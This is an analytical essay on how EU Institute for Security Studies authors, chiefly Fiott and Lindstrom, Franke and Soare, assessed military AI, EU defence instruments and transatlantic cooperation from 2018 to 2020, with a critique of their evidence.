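# What the EU Institute for Security Studies has argued about artificial intelligence in defence

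## The institute and the EU defence system it advises

The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) is the European Union's think tank on foreign, security and defence policy. It is an EU agency with headquarters in Paris, a liaison office in Brussels and, according to the EU, 40 staff. Its analysts study security questions, publish their conclusions and hold events for officials and scholars. The institute does not make policy, command troops, buy equipment or give out research funding.

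Since 2018 the institute has published a small number of works on artificial intelligence (AI) in defence. Fiott and Lindstrom (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treated AI as a help to EU missions abroad. Later authors turned to cooperation with the United States and NATO, and then to Europe's dependence on technology from elsewhere. These authors wanted EU bodies to act, but those bodies have less power in defence than their names suggest, which limits what such action could achieve.

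### From the Western European Union to the EU

The institute is older than the EU's defence policy. It began in the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation of western European states that existed alongside NATO. The WEU's *Decision of the WEU Council of Ministers* (1989) created an Institute for Security Studies in Paris to promote a European security identity and help the WEU pursue its aims. When the EU absorbed most of the WEU's work a decade later, it also took over the institute. The Council of the European Union, in which the member governments meet, adopted the founding act on 20 July 2001, and the WEU supplied the initial infrastructure, as Agence Europe (2001) reported. The institute became an EU body on 1 January 2002. Its director, Nicole Gnesotto, noted in the first newsletter that the EU's then fifteen member states now funded it but that it remained free to choose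 its research and reach its own conclusions, according to Agence Europe (2002). The WEU's satellite centre near Madrid moved to the EU at the same time. A few years later, the European Defence Agency replaced the WEU's two armaments bodies, according to the Egmont Institute (2013).

The Council of the European Union set the institute's present rules in *Council Decision 2014/75/CFSP* (2014). Each member state has one seat on the institute's Board, as does the European Commission, the EU's executive. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, chairs the Board or sends someone to do so. The Board appoints the director, approves the yearly work programme, and must agree unanimously on the budget. Member states contribute to the budget in proportion to their national income. The Political and Security Committee, made up of national ambassadors, exercises political supervision over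 the institute.

Governments have a good deal of control over the institute for a think tank, but the Council also guaranteed its director and analysts "intellectual independence and operational autonomy". The two can coexist because governments approve what the institute will study in a given year, while the analysts decide what they conclude. No legal text can settle how freely analysts criticise the ministries that fund them.

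The Council also named the intended readers, who are officials and experts of the Union and its member states. The publications are public, but analysts writing for Brussels officials assume that readers know a lot about committees and budget lines. Recent publications also carry a disclaimer. Andersson (2025), *Funding weapons together (or not)*, for example, states that the views are the author's alone and "do not necessarily reflect the views of the European Union". The 2018 argument should therefore be attributed to Fiott and Lindstrom rather than to the EU, even though Lindstrom was the institute's director at the time and Fiott its security and defence editor.

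### Briefs, Chaillot Papers and conference reports

The institute publishes in several formats, which carry different weight. Chaillot Papers are long studies, often with several contributors. Lindstrom describes them in a handbook entry, *EU Institute for Security Studies*, as the flagship series and the product of focused, in-depth research. A recent example, listed on the EUISS's *Publications* page, is the June 2026 study of how Europe can deter Russia, by Steven Everts, the current director, and Luigi Scazzieri. A Brief addresses one policy question and usually ends with advice. Fiott and Lindstrom's Brief is eight pages long, including endnotes. Commentaries are quick responses to events such as an election, a summit or a turn in a war.

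The EUISS uses the label "Analysis" more loosely, so readers can infer little from it about a publication's length or method. In July 2026 the institute applied it to an edited collection about Ukraine and a survey of nearly 200 EU digital initiatives, and in October to an interactive page on paying for Europe's defence build-up. The EUISS published 5 Chaillot Papers, 22 Briefs, 27 Commentaries and 3 reports in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

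Conference reports need the most care. The institute issued two on military AI in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the institute's 2018 Brief, is two pages long, and *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence* is three. Each summarises a day of discussion without naming any speaker or citing any evidence. About 70 people from EU institutions, governments, universities and industry attended the conference behind *Artificial Intelligence*, and readers cannot tell whether a given point came from a defence ministry, a professor or a company selling software. Such a report is decent evidence of what people in Brussels were saying in 2019, but weak evidence that what they said was true.

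The core texts on military AI, from 2018 to 2020, are three Briefs and these two reports. None is a long research study.

### Who decides about European forces

The EU has no army. Its member states lend it soldiers, ships and aircraft for missions under the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), the part of EU foreign policy that covers joint military and civilian missions abroad. In February 2024, the EU launched Operation Aspides with four frigates in response to Houthi attacks from Yemen. Around that time, some 3,500 military personnel and 1,300 civilian experts were serving on EU missions in Europe, Africa and Asia, according to a Brief that the EUISS excerpts in its annual report.

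A frigate lent to the EU comes with whatever software its own navy has bought, including any AI. An EU planner who wants better software on board has to persuade a national ministry, or else find a tool that an EU body can run itself. The EU Satellite Centre, the former WEU centre near Madrid, is one of the few that can.

Between missions, the EU tries to get its members to plan, develop and buy equipment together. Five names recur here, and they are easiest to tell apart through an example. Suppose several governments want a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

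Member states first list the military capabilities they agree they should develop in the *Capability Development Plan*. An entry states a need but provides no money. The *Coordinated Annual Review on Defence* (CARD) then compares national plans to identify countries that could buy or build the same thing. For example, the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a completed business case for loitering munitions under CARD, which opens the way to joint procurement. Through *Permanent Structured Cooperation* (PESCO), a group of willing governments can turn such an idea into a joint project and commit to it. The *European Defence Fund* (EDF), an EU budget line, can pay for part of the research and development if partners from different countries work together.

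The European Defence Agency (EDA) helps ministries at most of these stages but cannot give them orders. Its *EDA delivers value for Member States* (2026) lists five core tasks, including identifying shared priorities, harmonising requirements and pooling demand for common procurement.

Of these, the Fund is probably the one a think tank's recommendation could most easily influence. The Commission draws up the Fund's annual work programme, with national governments voting on the draft, and can add a call for AI projects without waiting for every general staff in Europe to change its plans. But its budget is modest. ICDS, an Estonian think tank, puts it at nearly €8 billion for 2021–27, with €1 billion in the 2026 programme. Clapp (2025), in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, puts the combined military research and development spending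 of the EU and its member states at €14.4 billion a year. The Fund's 2026 programme is roughly a fourteenth of that.

The EDA can also respond directly with a study, a workshop or a common vocabulary, all of which are inexpensive and non-binding. The Capability Development Plan, PESCO and CARD depend more on national governments. Governments must agree before the plan changes, and some of them must volunteer before a PESCO project exists. CARD can reveal an overlap between two countries' plans, but those countries must then act on it.

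Every route ends with a national defence ministry deciding whether to sign a contract. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees the central problem at this national level, in fragmented procurement, weak coordination and industrial rivalries between countries. It judges that EU instruments such as the Fund mainly ease financing strain and generate little additional spending. Even if an EU body adopted everything an EUISS author proposed, the armed forces of the 27 member states might still buy different equipment.

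### What military AI covers, and where the human stands

Fiott and Lindstrom use the Commission's definition of AI, which covers systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting on them, and that sometimes learn from experience. Some military uses are routine. Sensors in an engine can detect signs of a fault early enough for the supplier to ship a spare part before the engine fails. Software can search satellite images, and in 2018 the EU Satellite Centre already had a tool that found ships on open water and measured their length. Other programs flag unusual network traffic, simulate an opponent in an exercise or rank options for a planner. AI also allows weapons to find their own targets. Clapp observes that public discussion keeps returning to "killer robots" although the applications are much broader.

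The categories overlap. Software that recognises a vehicle in drone footage can help an analyst, and much the same software can guide a munition. The two uses differ in what happens after the recognition, particularly in whether a person has to act before an attack. Specialists describe the person as in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking.

Take the loitering munition again, and imagine that soldiers guarding an EU convoy launch it against a rocket launcher somewhere behind a ridge.

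- With a person *in the loop*, the munition finds a vehicle that matches, sends back the picture and goes on circling. It attacks only if the operator approves that target.
- With a person *on the loop*, the munition finds the vehicle, alerts the operator and starts its attack after a few seconds. The operator can call it off, but if the operator does nothing the attack goes ahead.
- With a person *out of the loop*, the soldiers set a search area and a description of the target before launch. After that the munition selects and attacks on its own, and nobody reviews the choice.

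A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only if the operator approves, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless the operator stops it. In practice, the second arrangement can also turn into the third, with the human "out of the loop". If the enemy jams the radio link, or the operator has ten munitions to watch and five seconds for each, the operator has little practical ability to call off an attack.

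Fiott and Lindstrom use two of the three terms. They call systems autonomous when the person is out of the loop and near-autonomous when the person is on it, and they imagine EU forces using both kinds for rescue and evacuation in the most dangerous missions. The panellists of June 2019 were stricter, at least in their wording, and agreed that humans should stay in the loop. The choice matters a lot for a munition but may not matter greatly for a vehicle that carries wounded soldiers, so an argument about "autonomy" in general is hard to assess.

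### Autumn 2018

When Fiott and Lindstrom published their paper in November 2018, the EU had a good deal of AI policy, but very little of it concerned defence. On 10 April, 25 European countries had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Two weeks later the Commission set out a European approach to AI, with €1.5 billion for AI research over 2018–2020 from Horizon 2020, the EU's civilian research programme. France had promised €1.5 billion by 2022, and Germany was preparing a national strategy.

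In defence, the EU had mostly intentions. The revised Capability Development Plan named AI as a priority across land, sea, air and the other domains. The Commission proposed to set aside 5% of the future European Defence Fund for disruptive technologies, a category wider than AI. The Fund was not yet fully established, and a small pilot scheme, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, was paying for the first projects. Fiott and Lindstrom said only that later PESCO projects might "eventually focus on AI".

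Meanwhile, on 12 September, the European Parliament passed a resolution on autonomous weapon systems that called for "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems". "Critical functions" usually means selecting and attacking targets. A system would normally meet the Parliament's demand with a person in the loop but not with the person out of it. For systems in between, it depends on how much time and information the operator has. The resolution did not bind national governments, whose diplomats were discussing such weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and whose ministries would decide which ones to buy.

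Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, developed algorithms to help analysts interpret video and images from drones and satellites, which collected more than any staff could watch. The algorithms were used for image analysis, a step before the use of weapons. By the time Fiott and Lindstrom wrote, the US commands for Africa and the Middle East were already using them on drone data. The European Defence Fund would not begin until 2021.

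## 2018 and 2019: AI as a help to EU missions

In 2018, Fiott and Lindstrom asked how AI could help the EU deal with threats to its security. They regarded AI as a *strategic enabler*, something that improves other capabilities without being one itself, though people often speak of it as a capability that an army might acquire, like a tank. They therefore preferred phrases like "AI-enabled cyber-defence" and "AI-supported supply chain management".

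Fiott and Lindstrom argued that AI differs from enablers that armed forces already depend on, such as electricity and fuel, because it changes how people reach decisions in a conflict. Fuel gets a frigate to the waters off Somalia, but software that sorts boats there into ordinary and suspicious ones influences which boat the captain stops, even if the captain still gives every order.

This distinction fits some uses of AI better than others. For a commander, a program that predicts when an engine part will wear out is quite a lot like electricity, but a program that ranks military plans is not. Fiott and Lindstrom put both under one label, so a reader can learn little from the label alone about how far a given system will shape decisions.

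They also observed that most advances were coming from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and concluded that defence planners needed good relations with civilian firms and research institutes. The EU Military Committee, which represents the member states' chiefs of defence, made the same observation with more alarm in the *Military Advice on the Artificial Intelligence Practical Implementation Roadmap* (2025) from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The committee warned that civilian firms' control of the leading models weakens the EU's strategic autonomy, meaning its ability to act without depending on others.

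### Detection

Fiott and Lindstrom sorted the uses of AI in EU missions into detection, preparation and protection. The best example is in detection, where the EU Satellite Centre has a tool that finds ships without an analyst's help. Fiott and Lindstrom hoped that Operation Atalanta, the EU's counter-piracy mission, might one day go further by combining satellite images with drone footage and data from other sensors, and using deep learning to pick out vessels that behave abnormally.

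Detecting "abnormal" behaviour is much harder than finding a ship, which an analyst can confirm by looking at the picture. What counts as abnormal depends on what is normal in those waters, and a fishing boat that drifts for hours may look a lot like a pirate boat waiting for a target. Fiott and Lindstrom gave no error rate for either task.

They made a larger claim about conflicts on land, that EU analysts could use AI to search public sources for signs that a country was becoming unstable and so "close the gap between detection and early action". In a later EUISS Brief, *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, Bressan (2024) examined the early warning system that the EU has run since 2012. Each year a statistical model ranks countries outside the EU by their risk of violent conflict over the next one to four years. It uses public data on repression, inequality, infant mortality, past fighting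 and similar factors. Officials add intelligence and expert judgement, since the model cannot account for very recent events. Senior managers then choose 10 priorities for prevention from a list of 20 cases.

Bressan found this process better than most but saw two weaknesses in it. The model is good at identifying places at risk of civil war, particularly where there has been fighting before. It is poor at anticipating a first outbreak in a peaceful country, or an invasion such as Russia's of Ukraine. Automated analysis of text might help with that.

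Better software would do little for the other weakness, poor follow-up to warnings, which Bressan considered greater. After a warning, EU delegations have to report on what they do, but they usually get no extra money and are not bound to follow the recommendations. The EU made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the crisis of 2012. In Burkina Faso, its spending rose only from 2016, although the warning signs dated from before 2015. Bressan could compare spending only with public warnings, because the EU keeps its list of priority countries secret. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with Fiott and Lindstrom's hope, since much of the gap between detection and action arises after detection has worked. Bressan proposed agreeing in advance what a warning would trigger and setting the money aside, as humanitarian agencies do for floods and storms.

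Participants in a 2025 workshop on conflict early warning still listed data availability, funding and turning data into usable insight as problems, according to the *Workshop Proceedings* from the JRC, the European Commission's research service.

### Preparation

Before a mission starts, planners draft a concept for managing the crisis, then a concept of operations and an operational plan. Fiott and Lindstrom suggested that software could rank the options against preset criteria, such as cost, staffing, equipment, the effect on local communities and, "in the extreme", likely casualties.

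Suppose that software produces such a ranking for two missions, which planners have scored out of ten for low cost and for their effect on local people. The first mission gets 8 and 4, and the second gets 5 and 8. If the two criteria count equally, the second mission wins by 6.5 to 6. If cost counts for 70%, the first wins by 6.8 to 5.9. The software's sums are correct both times, and the choice of weights determines which mission wins. Fiott and Lindstrom hoped that AI would give the ambassadors on the Political and Security Committee a more complete picture of a crisis. They did not discuss who would set the weights, which is arguably the political part of the job.

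The institute's papers from these years recognised that prediction is harder where data are scarce. Levantino and Stroppa (2026), two researchers at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, treated this as a central difficulty in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union’s Civilian Common Security and Defence*, their study of possible uses of AI across the EU's civilian missions (13 in April 2026). Crises tend to damage the institutions that collect data. A system trained on one region may also misjudge another, and it has few examples of rare events to learn from.

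Levantino and Stroppa were still fairly hopeful about planning, and more so about matching staff and equipment to needs than about predicting crises, but their working examples came largely from other fields. The United Nations Development Programme uses software to match staff to postings by expertise, language and availability, and relief workers used AI to filter and locate reports after the 2015 Nepal earthquake. These examples make Fiott and Lindstrom's ideas more plausible but do not show that they work in an EU mission. In April 2026 Levantino and Stroppa could find no finished, public EU guidance on AI in civilian missions. They advised the EU to begin with small, reversible pilots in low-risk work such as translating and designing training.

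Fiott and Lindstrom also suggested using AI in training. It could imitate an armed group in an exercise by drawing on the group's past actions, though they doubted that it could reproduce the surprise of a terrorist attack. They cited a 2016 test in which an AI running on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, beat a fighter pilot in simulated combat. However, a simulated dogfight has fixed rules and a clear winner, which planners in a civil war do not have.

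### Protection

The third group of uses was meant to keep EU personnel safe. Fiott and Lindstrom proposed AI systems to guard convoys in hostile areas, noting that aid workers and diplomats use the same roads. They thought loitering munitions could support troops facing a terrorist attack or an enemy able to keep them out of an area. AI could also monitor EU networks for unauthorised activity and expose faked images or recordings.

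Fiott and Lindstrom's example of the danger was Mali, where the EU has trained the national army. In June 2017, after terrorists attacked a leisure centre near the capital, Bamako, the EU training mission sent its quick reaction force. The case shows that a training mission can suddenly need armed protection. It supports the use of loitering munitions less well, because Fiott and Lindstrom did not explain what such a weapon would have done at a site full of civilians.

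Fiott and Lindstrom also suggested that AI could help personnel tell hostile forces from civilians when fighters disguise themselves or take hostages. This is probably the most demanding claim in the Brief. Clothing and posture may be as misleading in camera images as they are to a soldier, and a mistake could kill someone. They gave the idea one sentence and cited no test of it.

By May 2025 the EU Military Committee saw AI as already in use in the war in Ukraine, in autonomous systems and decision-making tools. Its own plans were at an early stage. The roadmap the EEAS circulated has three phases, and the committee left all the dates open. The first phase covers threat analysis, scoping pilot projects and common data standards. The second covers larger projects under PESCO and the European Defence Fund, and the third covers integrating AI across EU missions. Six and a half years after Fiott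 and Lindstrom wrote, most of the uses of AI they imagined for missions were still only planned.

### Factories and databases

Fiott and Lindstrom thought that AI could also help the defence industry. Designers could use it to model how a prototype would perform and what its upkeep would cost. Robots could make up for a shortage of skilled workers, and software could search for new suppliers and check that supplies would be secure in a crisis. These ordinary industrial uses depend less on the special conditions of an EU mission than any in the previous three groups. Fiott and Lindstrom gave no figures for savings.

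A more specific idea was to apply AI to the databases and catalogues that EU bodies keep of the equipment member states have or need. AI could track these inventories, find redundancies and estimate running costs. An EU agency could do this without buying a weapon or sending anyone abroad. But the software would have only the data that ministries chose to enter, so it would miss any shortage that a ministry hid from its allies.

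### What the article and patent counts show

Figures on defence spending for AI were scarce, so Fiott and Lindstrom searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "Artificial Intelligence". They found about 62,000 peer-reviewed articles published since 2008. Research centres in the EU's then 28 member states had published 19,051 of them, or 30.7%. China had 9,671 (15.6%) and the United States 9,572 (15.4%).

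The EU total includes 3,547 articles from the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020. Without them, the total is 15,504, or 25%, still well ahead of China and the United States. That figure may be too low, since an article with a British and a French author could count for both countries.

The bigger problem is that the article count shows almost nothing about whether Europe could build a military system, only that it had many people publishing on AI. The count compares 28 countries with one, gives minor articles the same weight as major ones, and misses work on machine learning that does not use the search term. It also leaves out work that companies and armies do not publish, which matters a good deal when companies are making most of the advances. Fiott and Lindstrom themselves warned that research output is an unreliable guide to investment, particularly in defence.

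To show that research was not turning into products, they cited the European Patent Register, which listed just over 200 AI-related patents, many from non-EU manufacturers, compared with over 450 for cloud computing and over 10,000 for automobile products. These figures are weaker evidence than the article counts because they compare AI with other, in some cases much older, technologies in Europe and include no American or Chinese register. They do not establish that Europe was slow to turn research into products, though it may well have been.

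### Reading and reasoning

Fiott and Lindstrom expected AI systems to "take time to mature" and to work alongside people "for quite some time" before gaining much autonomy. They gave no dates, so almost any outcome would fit their forecast. They were more precise about what AI could do in 2018. They wrote that it could read data but that there was still a gap between reading and reasoning, so people remained vital for interpreting what it had read.

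That gap has narrowed greatly. In April 2026 Levantino and Stroppa described general-purpose AI systems, including widely used chatbots, that organise information, predict developments from existing data and suggest courses of action. Suggesting a sensible course of action requires interpreting the data. Fiott and Lindstrom's remark was fair in 2018, but it no longer describes AI accurately.

The suggestions can still be wrong. Levantino and Stroppa warned that generative AI, which produces text or images, can give fluent but false answers, and that untrained staff may trust them. Commanders have used AI despite these problems. Levantino and Stroppa cited press reports from February and March 2026 that US forces had used Claude, a commercial AI model, in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

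The change matters for Fiott and Lindstrom's case for human control. The case weakens as models improve if it depends on machines being unable to reason, but not if it depends on the need for somebody to answer for a death. The EU Military Committee wrote in 2025 that AI can support but not replace human judgement in targeting, and that legal compliance and human validation remain essential to avoid operational risks. That reason may also weaken as AI improves, because a more reliable system would pose fewer such risks.

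### Cautions, and not much advice

Fiott and Lindstrom asked who would be accountable if a system went beyond the limits people had set, and warned that a conflict might get worse as a result. They raised legal and moral doubts about using AI to identify, track and target individuals, and about facial recognition in civilian border missions. They also feared that AI weapons would spread to armed groups.

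The worry about facial recognition remains justified. Levantino and Stroppa found that its accuracy still depends heavily on image quality and on whether the training data represent the people in front of the camera. They also noted that EU law now treats several border uses of AI as high-risk. In 2019, members of the European Parliament made their approval of the European Defence Fund conditional on a ban on funding research into lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

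The 2018 Brief makes few direct recommendations for a text aimed at policymakers. Fiott and Lindstrom wanted more effort to turn basic research into applied work, continued investment, and closer ties with civilian firms. They saw the European Defence Fund as a chance to consider how much to invest in military AI, and thought joint reflection with NATO could help. They proposed no sum, deadline or specific project. Their aim was to offer "a few analytical pointers", so it would be unfair to judge the Brief as a failed programme, but its advice was too general for an official to act on.

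### Five governments and a conference

On 17 May 2019 Finland, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands issued a "food-for-thought" paper on digitalisation and AI in defence. In Brussels, the term means a non-binding text meant to start a discussion. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the five governments called on member states to consider AI's strategic role in EU defence, gave ethics a key place, and listed questions for each country to answer. In a 2020 EUISS Brief on digital armed forces, Fiott wrote that the paper reflected a worry that Europe's militaries could not fully function against opponents who made better use of computing and data.

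In *Jump-starting Europe's work on military artificial intelligence*, Borchert and Brandlhuber (2019) proposed something more concrete, a common framework for sharing data, computing power and testing facilities. A jointly developed system needs data that several armed forces are willing to share, and both the Brief and the five governments' questions had left this practical obstacle largely open.

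Less than a month after the five-government paper, the EUISS held its Brussels conference with the Estonian and Finnish defence ministries and the two countries' missions to the EU. The EUISS says the speakers came from NATO, the European Parliament, the Commission, the European Defence Agency, the Satellite Centre and elsewhere. According to the conference report, most panellists expected AI to transform warfare, especially in targeting, surveillance, communications and logistics. They agreed that Europe must not fall behind, and that talk of "killer robots" was drawing attention away from useful work in areas such as search and rescue.

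Several questions stayed open, though the report does not record who disagreed with whom. Member states and NATO allies had different approaches to AI, which could make it harder for their forces to operate together. Developers outside Europe might not build in ethical safeguards, and nobody knew how imported systems would affect the European market. Participants saw AI as a way to offset personnel shortages, but ministries lacked people who could use it, and most young engineers preferred civilian jobs.

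The suggestions were slightly more specific than those of 2018. The European Defence Fund could pay for AI in communications, cyber defence and logistics, and armed forces could adapt many of the EU's civilian guidelines on trustworthy AI. Speakers also wanted EU institutions to cooperate more closely and to study the power of private technology companies. In late August, EU defence ministers discussed AI with a panel of technology leaders in Helsinki, according to the EEAS's *EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts*.

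### Franke's objection

Ulrike Franke (2019), an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued in *Not Smart Enough* that European governments had written at length about AI's effects on jobs and society but had mostly avoided its military uses, apart from the debate on killer robots. She added that experts on military AI were focusing on the United States and China and ignoring Europe.

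She compared the three largest European powers, using official documents, interviews and industry reports. In September 2019 France had become the first European state to publish a military AI strategy, and it planned to spend €100 million a year on AI research for defence. Germany's 47-page national strategy had a single sentence on security and defence. A German army office published a paper with its own ideas in October 2019, and one of the paper's authors told her that the defence ministry was not particularly pleased. Britain had many military documents that touched on AI but no strategy connecting them.

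Her evidence is limited to three countries and to interviews from 2019, but later evidence supports her. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues, citing the European Defence Agency, reported that only three EU member states had produced a national strategy on military AI, and that only France had published its strategy.

Franke's complaint was mainly about governments, and Fiott and Lindstrom had at least tried to fill the gap. She shared their view of AI as an enabler, but added a test that their Brief does not easily pass. She argued that making existing work faster or cheaper is useful, but that a technology is ground-breaking only if it gives armed forces new capabilities or tactics. Her main example was the swarm, a large group of drones or other machines that coordinate their movements and attack from many directions. Fiott and Lindstrom mentioned swarms once, as a way to help EU troops see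 what was happening around them in cities. They wrote about missions abroad, where the EU had a role, and said little about how European armies would fight an enemy that used swarms.

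## 2019 and 2020: cooperation with the United States and NATO

A war against such an enemy would be more NATO's responsibility than the EU's, and European armies would expect to fight it beside American forces. On 14 November 2019, the EUISS and Finland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, ran a conference in Brussels on whether the EU and NATO could cooperate on AI. Four months later, EUISS analyst Simona Soare asked what American plans for military AI meant for Europe.

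### The November 2019 conference

Participants suggested that the EU and NATO divide work on AI much as they already do on hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. NATO deals with the more military side of these threats and the EU with the rest. For AI, the EU would lead on technology that has both civilian and military uses, and NATO would lead on military standards.

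Some of the EUISS report's proposals concern data. Algorithms usually improve with more examples, so it makes sense for allies to pool their data, but only if they label it the same way. If one navy labels a boat "patrol craft" and another labels the same type "small warship", a program trained on both sets of images will learn a distinction that does not exist. Participants thought common labelling was a good place to start.

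Other proposals dealt with differences in AI capability between countries. Some participants thought these were inevitable and that an army with little AI of its own would have to trust an ally's. They wanted common certification, standard interfaces, and systems built from modules, some shared and some kept national. A country could then keep its radar's recognition software secret but share the results in a format its neighbours can read. Participants also suggested an "AI Centre of Excellence", but the report does not specify a budget, host or task for it.

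The obstacles were largely political. The EU and NATO sometimes differed on lethal autonomous weapons and on how far governments should steer the defence industry. Neither had a military AI strategy, and some EU governments had not published a position. Participants also disagreed about how much weight to give ethics when other powers largely ignored it. Some said European rules would have little effect as long as the technology came from elsewhere. That seems too pessimistic, since a buyer can refuse a weapon or set conditions on it, though it has less room to do so without an alternative supplier.

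### Soare's argument

In March 2020 the institute published Soare's Brief, *Digital divide? Transatlantic defence cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Soare argues that the United States is adopting military AI to keep its lead over China and, to a lesser extent, Russia, while Europe invests less in AI and adopts it more slowly. In her view, European forces must remain able to exchange data and operate with American forces. She warns that a "transatlantic digital divide" could open up and weaken joint operations, allied decision-making and the deterrence of Russia.

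The American premise rests on the US Department of Defense's 2019 AI strategy. Like Fiott and Lindstrom, Soare described AI as a strategic enabler, but she meant a much larger system than a ship detector. The Pentagon wanted AI to connect sensors, cloud computing and command systems so that US forces could threaten an enemy on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace at once. The enemy would have to respond to every threat, and each response might expose a weakness. The Pentagon praised the talent of foreign allies in the strategy's unclassified summary but did not mention NATO or the European allies.

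Soare gave a military and a political reason for Europeans to care about keeping up. Forces that cannot exchange data cannot easily fight together, and she regarded some interoperability as a prerequisite for America's continued commitment to defending Europe.

The divide could affect decisions. For example, American software might combine satellite images, radio intercepts and drone footage and indicate that Russian units near Estonia are preparing to attack. The United States might then want NATO to respond within hours. An ally that received the finding but had no system to process the underlying data could either trust the Americans or ask for more time, which the alliance might not have.

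Soare expected smaller allies to face this problem most often. She thought AI might follow the pattern of cyber capabilities, where a few countries have the full range and the others adopt simpler tools or specialise in a niche. The others would then depend on the few in operations and collective decisions, and could be drawn into a conflict that Washington had not intended.

Her examples of American unilateralism are less convincing. She cited the US withdrawal from Syria and the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani as recent cases of the tensions that unequal information could contribute to. These cases show that Washington sometimes acts without its allies, but not that a gap in AI contributed to either decision or that better shared software would have changed it.

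### American problems with the same technology

Soare did not present the United States as a smooth adopter. She described three obstacles, and thought that Europeans faced them too.

One was the Pentagon's relationship with industry. Private companies outspend governments on emerging technologies, but some distrusted military uses of their work. The Pentagon also bought slowly and kept its data in separate, unreliable stores. Soare's example was JEDI, a $10 billion programme for a common military cloud. A long dispute over the contract also delayed a shared library of algorithms and data that was supposed to run on the cloud. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, which lends some support to her point.

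Another obstacle was speed. The Pentagon wanted to adopt software within three months to two years, although its acquisitions took 7.5 years on average. Project Maven, the programme for analysing drone video, had gone from prototype to deployment and a first upgrade in less than three years. Soare warned that such cases are misleading, because a prototype often reaches only the unit that tested it. AI is also easier to add to the F-35, a fighter built around software, than to the much older F-16. She quoted researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who expected investments in AI for operations and mission support to yield products in perhaps 5–15 years.

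Finally, the Pentagon had to divide its money between readiness (having units that can fight now) and modernisation. Predictive maintenance could ease the choice by saving an estimated $3–5 billion a year if the Air Force used it on every aircraft. Critics said, however, that the Trump administration still favoured readiness and the size of the force. The defence secretary, Mark Esper, wanted to retire old equipment to pay for new technology, but Soare doubted that Congress and the armed services would let him.

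These obstacles weaken Soare's account of the divide more than she allowed. She wrote that American AI programmes ran for under two years, while Europeans might need ten years to acquire similar capabilities. But the two-year figure is for prototypes and limited deployment, and she had called such timelines misleading a few pages earlier. If wide deployment takes the United States 5–15 years, then ten years for Europe does not look so slow. The United States was probably well ahead in 2020 anyway, but her comparison does not show by how much.

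### The figures

Soare's evidence on Europe is a set of statistics that measure rather different things.

She wrote, without citing a source, that 7 of the EU's 27 countries accounted for 90% of European defence research and development in AI. If that is right, most EU governments were contributing very little. But we should expect some concentration, because the seven largest EU economies produce about three quarters of the Union's output.

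Her figure for private investment has a clearer source. Citing a December 2018 OECD paper, she wrote that the EU attracted 8% of the world's private equity investment in AI, and that most of this went to the United Kingdom. Without the UK, she expected the EU's share to be about 4%, similar to Israel's. This is good evidence that European AI companies were short of capital, but only indirect evidence about armed forces, which often buy software from abroad.

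Using data from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Soare also reported that 34% of NATO members (ten of the 29 at the time) and 48% of NATO's partners used Chinese AI surveillance technology. She saw this as a new problem for the alliance, which had never depended on Soviet or Russian security technology to a comparable degree. The figure is a reason to ask where the data go, but it is weak evidence of whether allied armies can operate together, because buying Chinese cameras for a city's police does not connect them to the country's air defences.

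Soare put the cost of closing Europe's digital gaps at $30–50 billion a year for a decade, or $300–500 billion in total. The estimate comes from a 2017 Munich Security Conference report, *More European, More Connected and More Capable*, which predates the Pentagon's AI strategy by two years. It covers digital modernisation in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of military AI specifically.

Soare compared this sum, $30–50 billion, with the EU countries' yearly spending on defence research and development, which was smaller. That makes modernisation look less affordable than it was, since modernising an army mostly means buying and upgrading equipment. Her figure of €44.5 billion for all European defence investment is a better comparison. At early 2020 exchange rates, the sum was about €27–45 billion, so digital modernisation would have taken between three fifths and all of that investment.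 Soare was right that Europe could not sustain this on its 2020 budgets.

Those budgets have since grown. In *Low trust* (Spatafora, Everts and Ekman, 2025), the institute's Chaillot Paper on transatlantic relations, Luigi Scazzieri notes that European members of NATO have agreed to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2035 and that the EU is offering its members €150 billion in cheap loans. Money is still a constraint, but less so than when Soare wrote.

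### Fewer American soldiers

In the most original part of the Brief, on US troops in Europe, Soare saw clear benefits in American AI, including better awareness of threats, sturdier communications and more mobile small units. But if AI lets a battalion survive and fight where a larger force was once necessary, Washington has less reason to pay for the larger force. She thought a large American presence could become "strategically and financially untenable".

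An American battalion in the Baltic states means a Russian attack there would kill Americans, which makes an American response more likely. Soare doubted that allies would find an automated warehouse of American equipment as reassuring. The warehouse could supply reinforcements, but losing it would put less pressure on a president to send them.

Soare's worry about troop numbers was well founded, but the pressure to cut them has so far come from causes other than AI. Scazzieri writes that Washington wants to move military resources to the Pacific and the defence of the US homeland. In the EUISS Brief *More arrows to Europe's quiver* (September 2026), Giuseppe Spatafora writes that the administration threatened to withdraw forces from NATO commitments because of disagreements over the war in Iran. Neither author gives AI as a reason, though it may still make such cuts easier to justify, as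 Soare expected.

### Could Europe leapfrog?

Soare also saw some reason for optimism. She argued that Europeans had less old software to replace than the Americans and more equipment still in development, so they could build AI into it from the start and "leapfrog forward in operational readiness and effectiveness".

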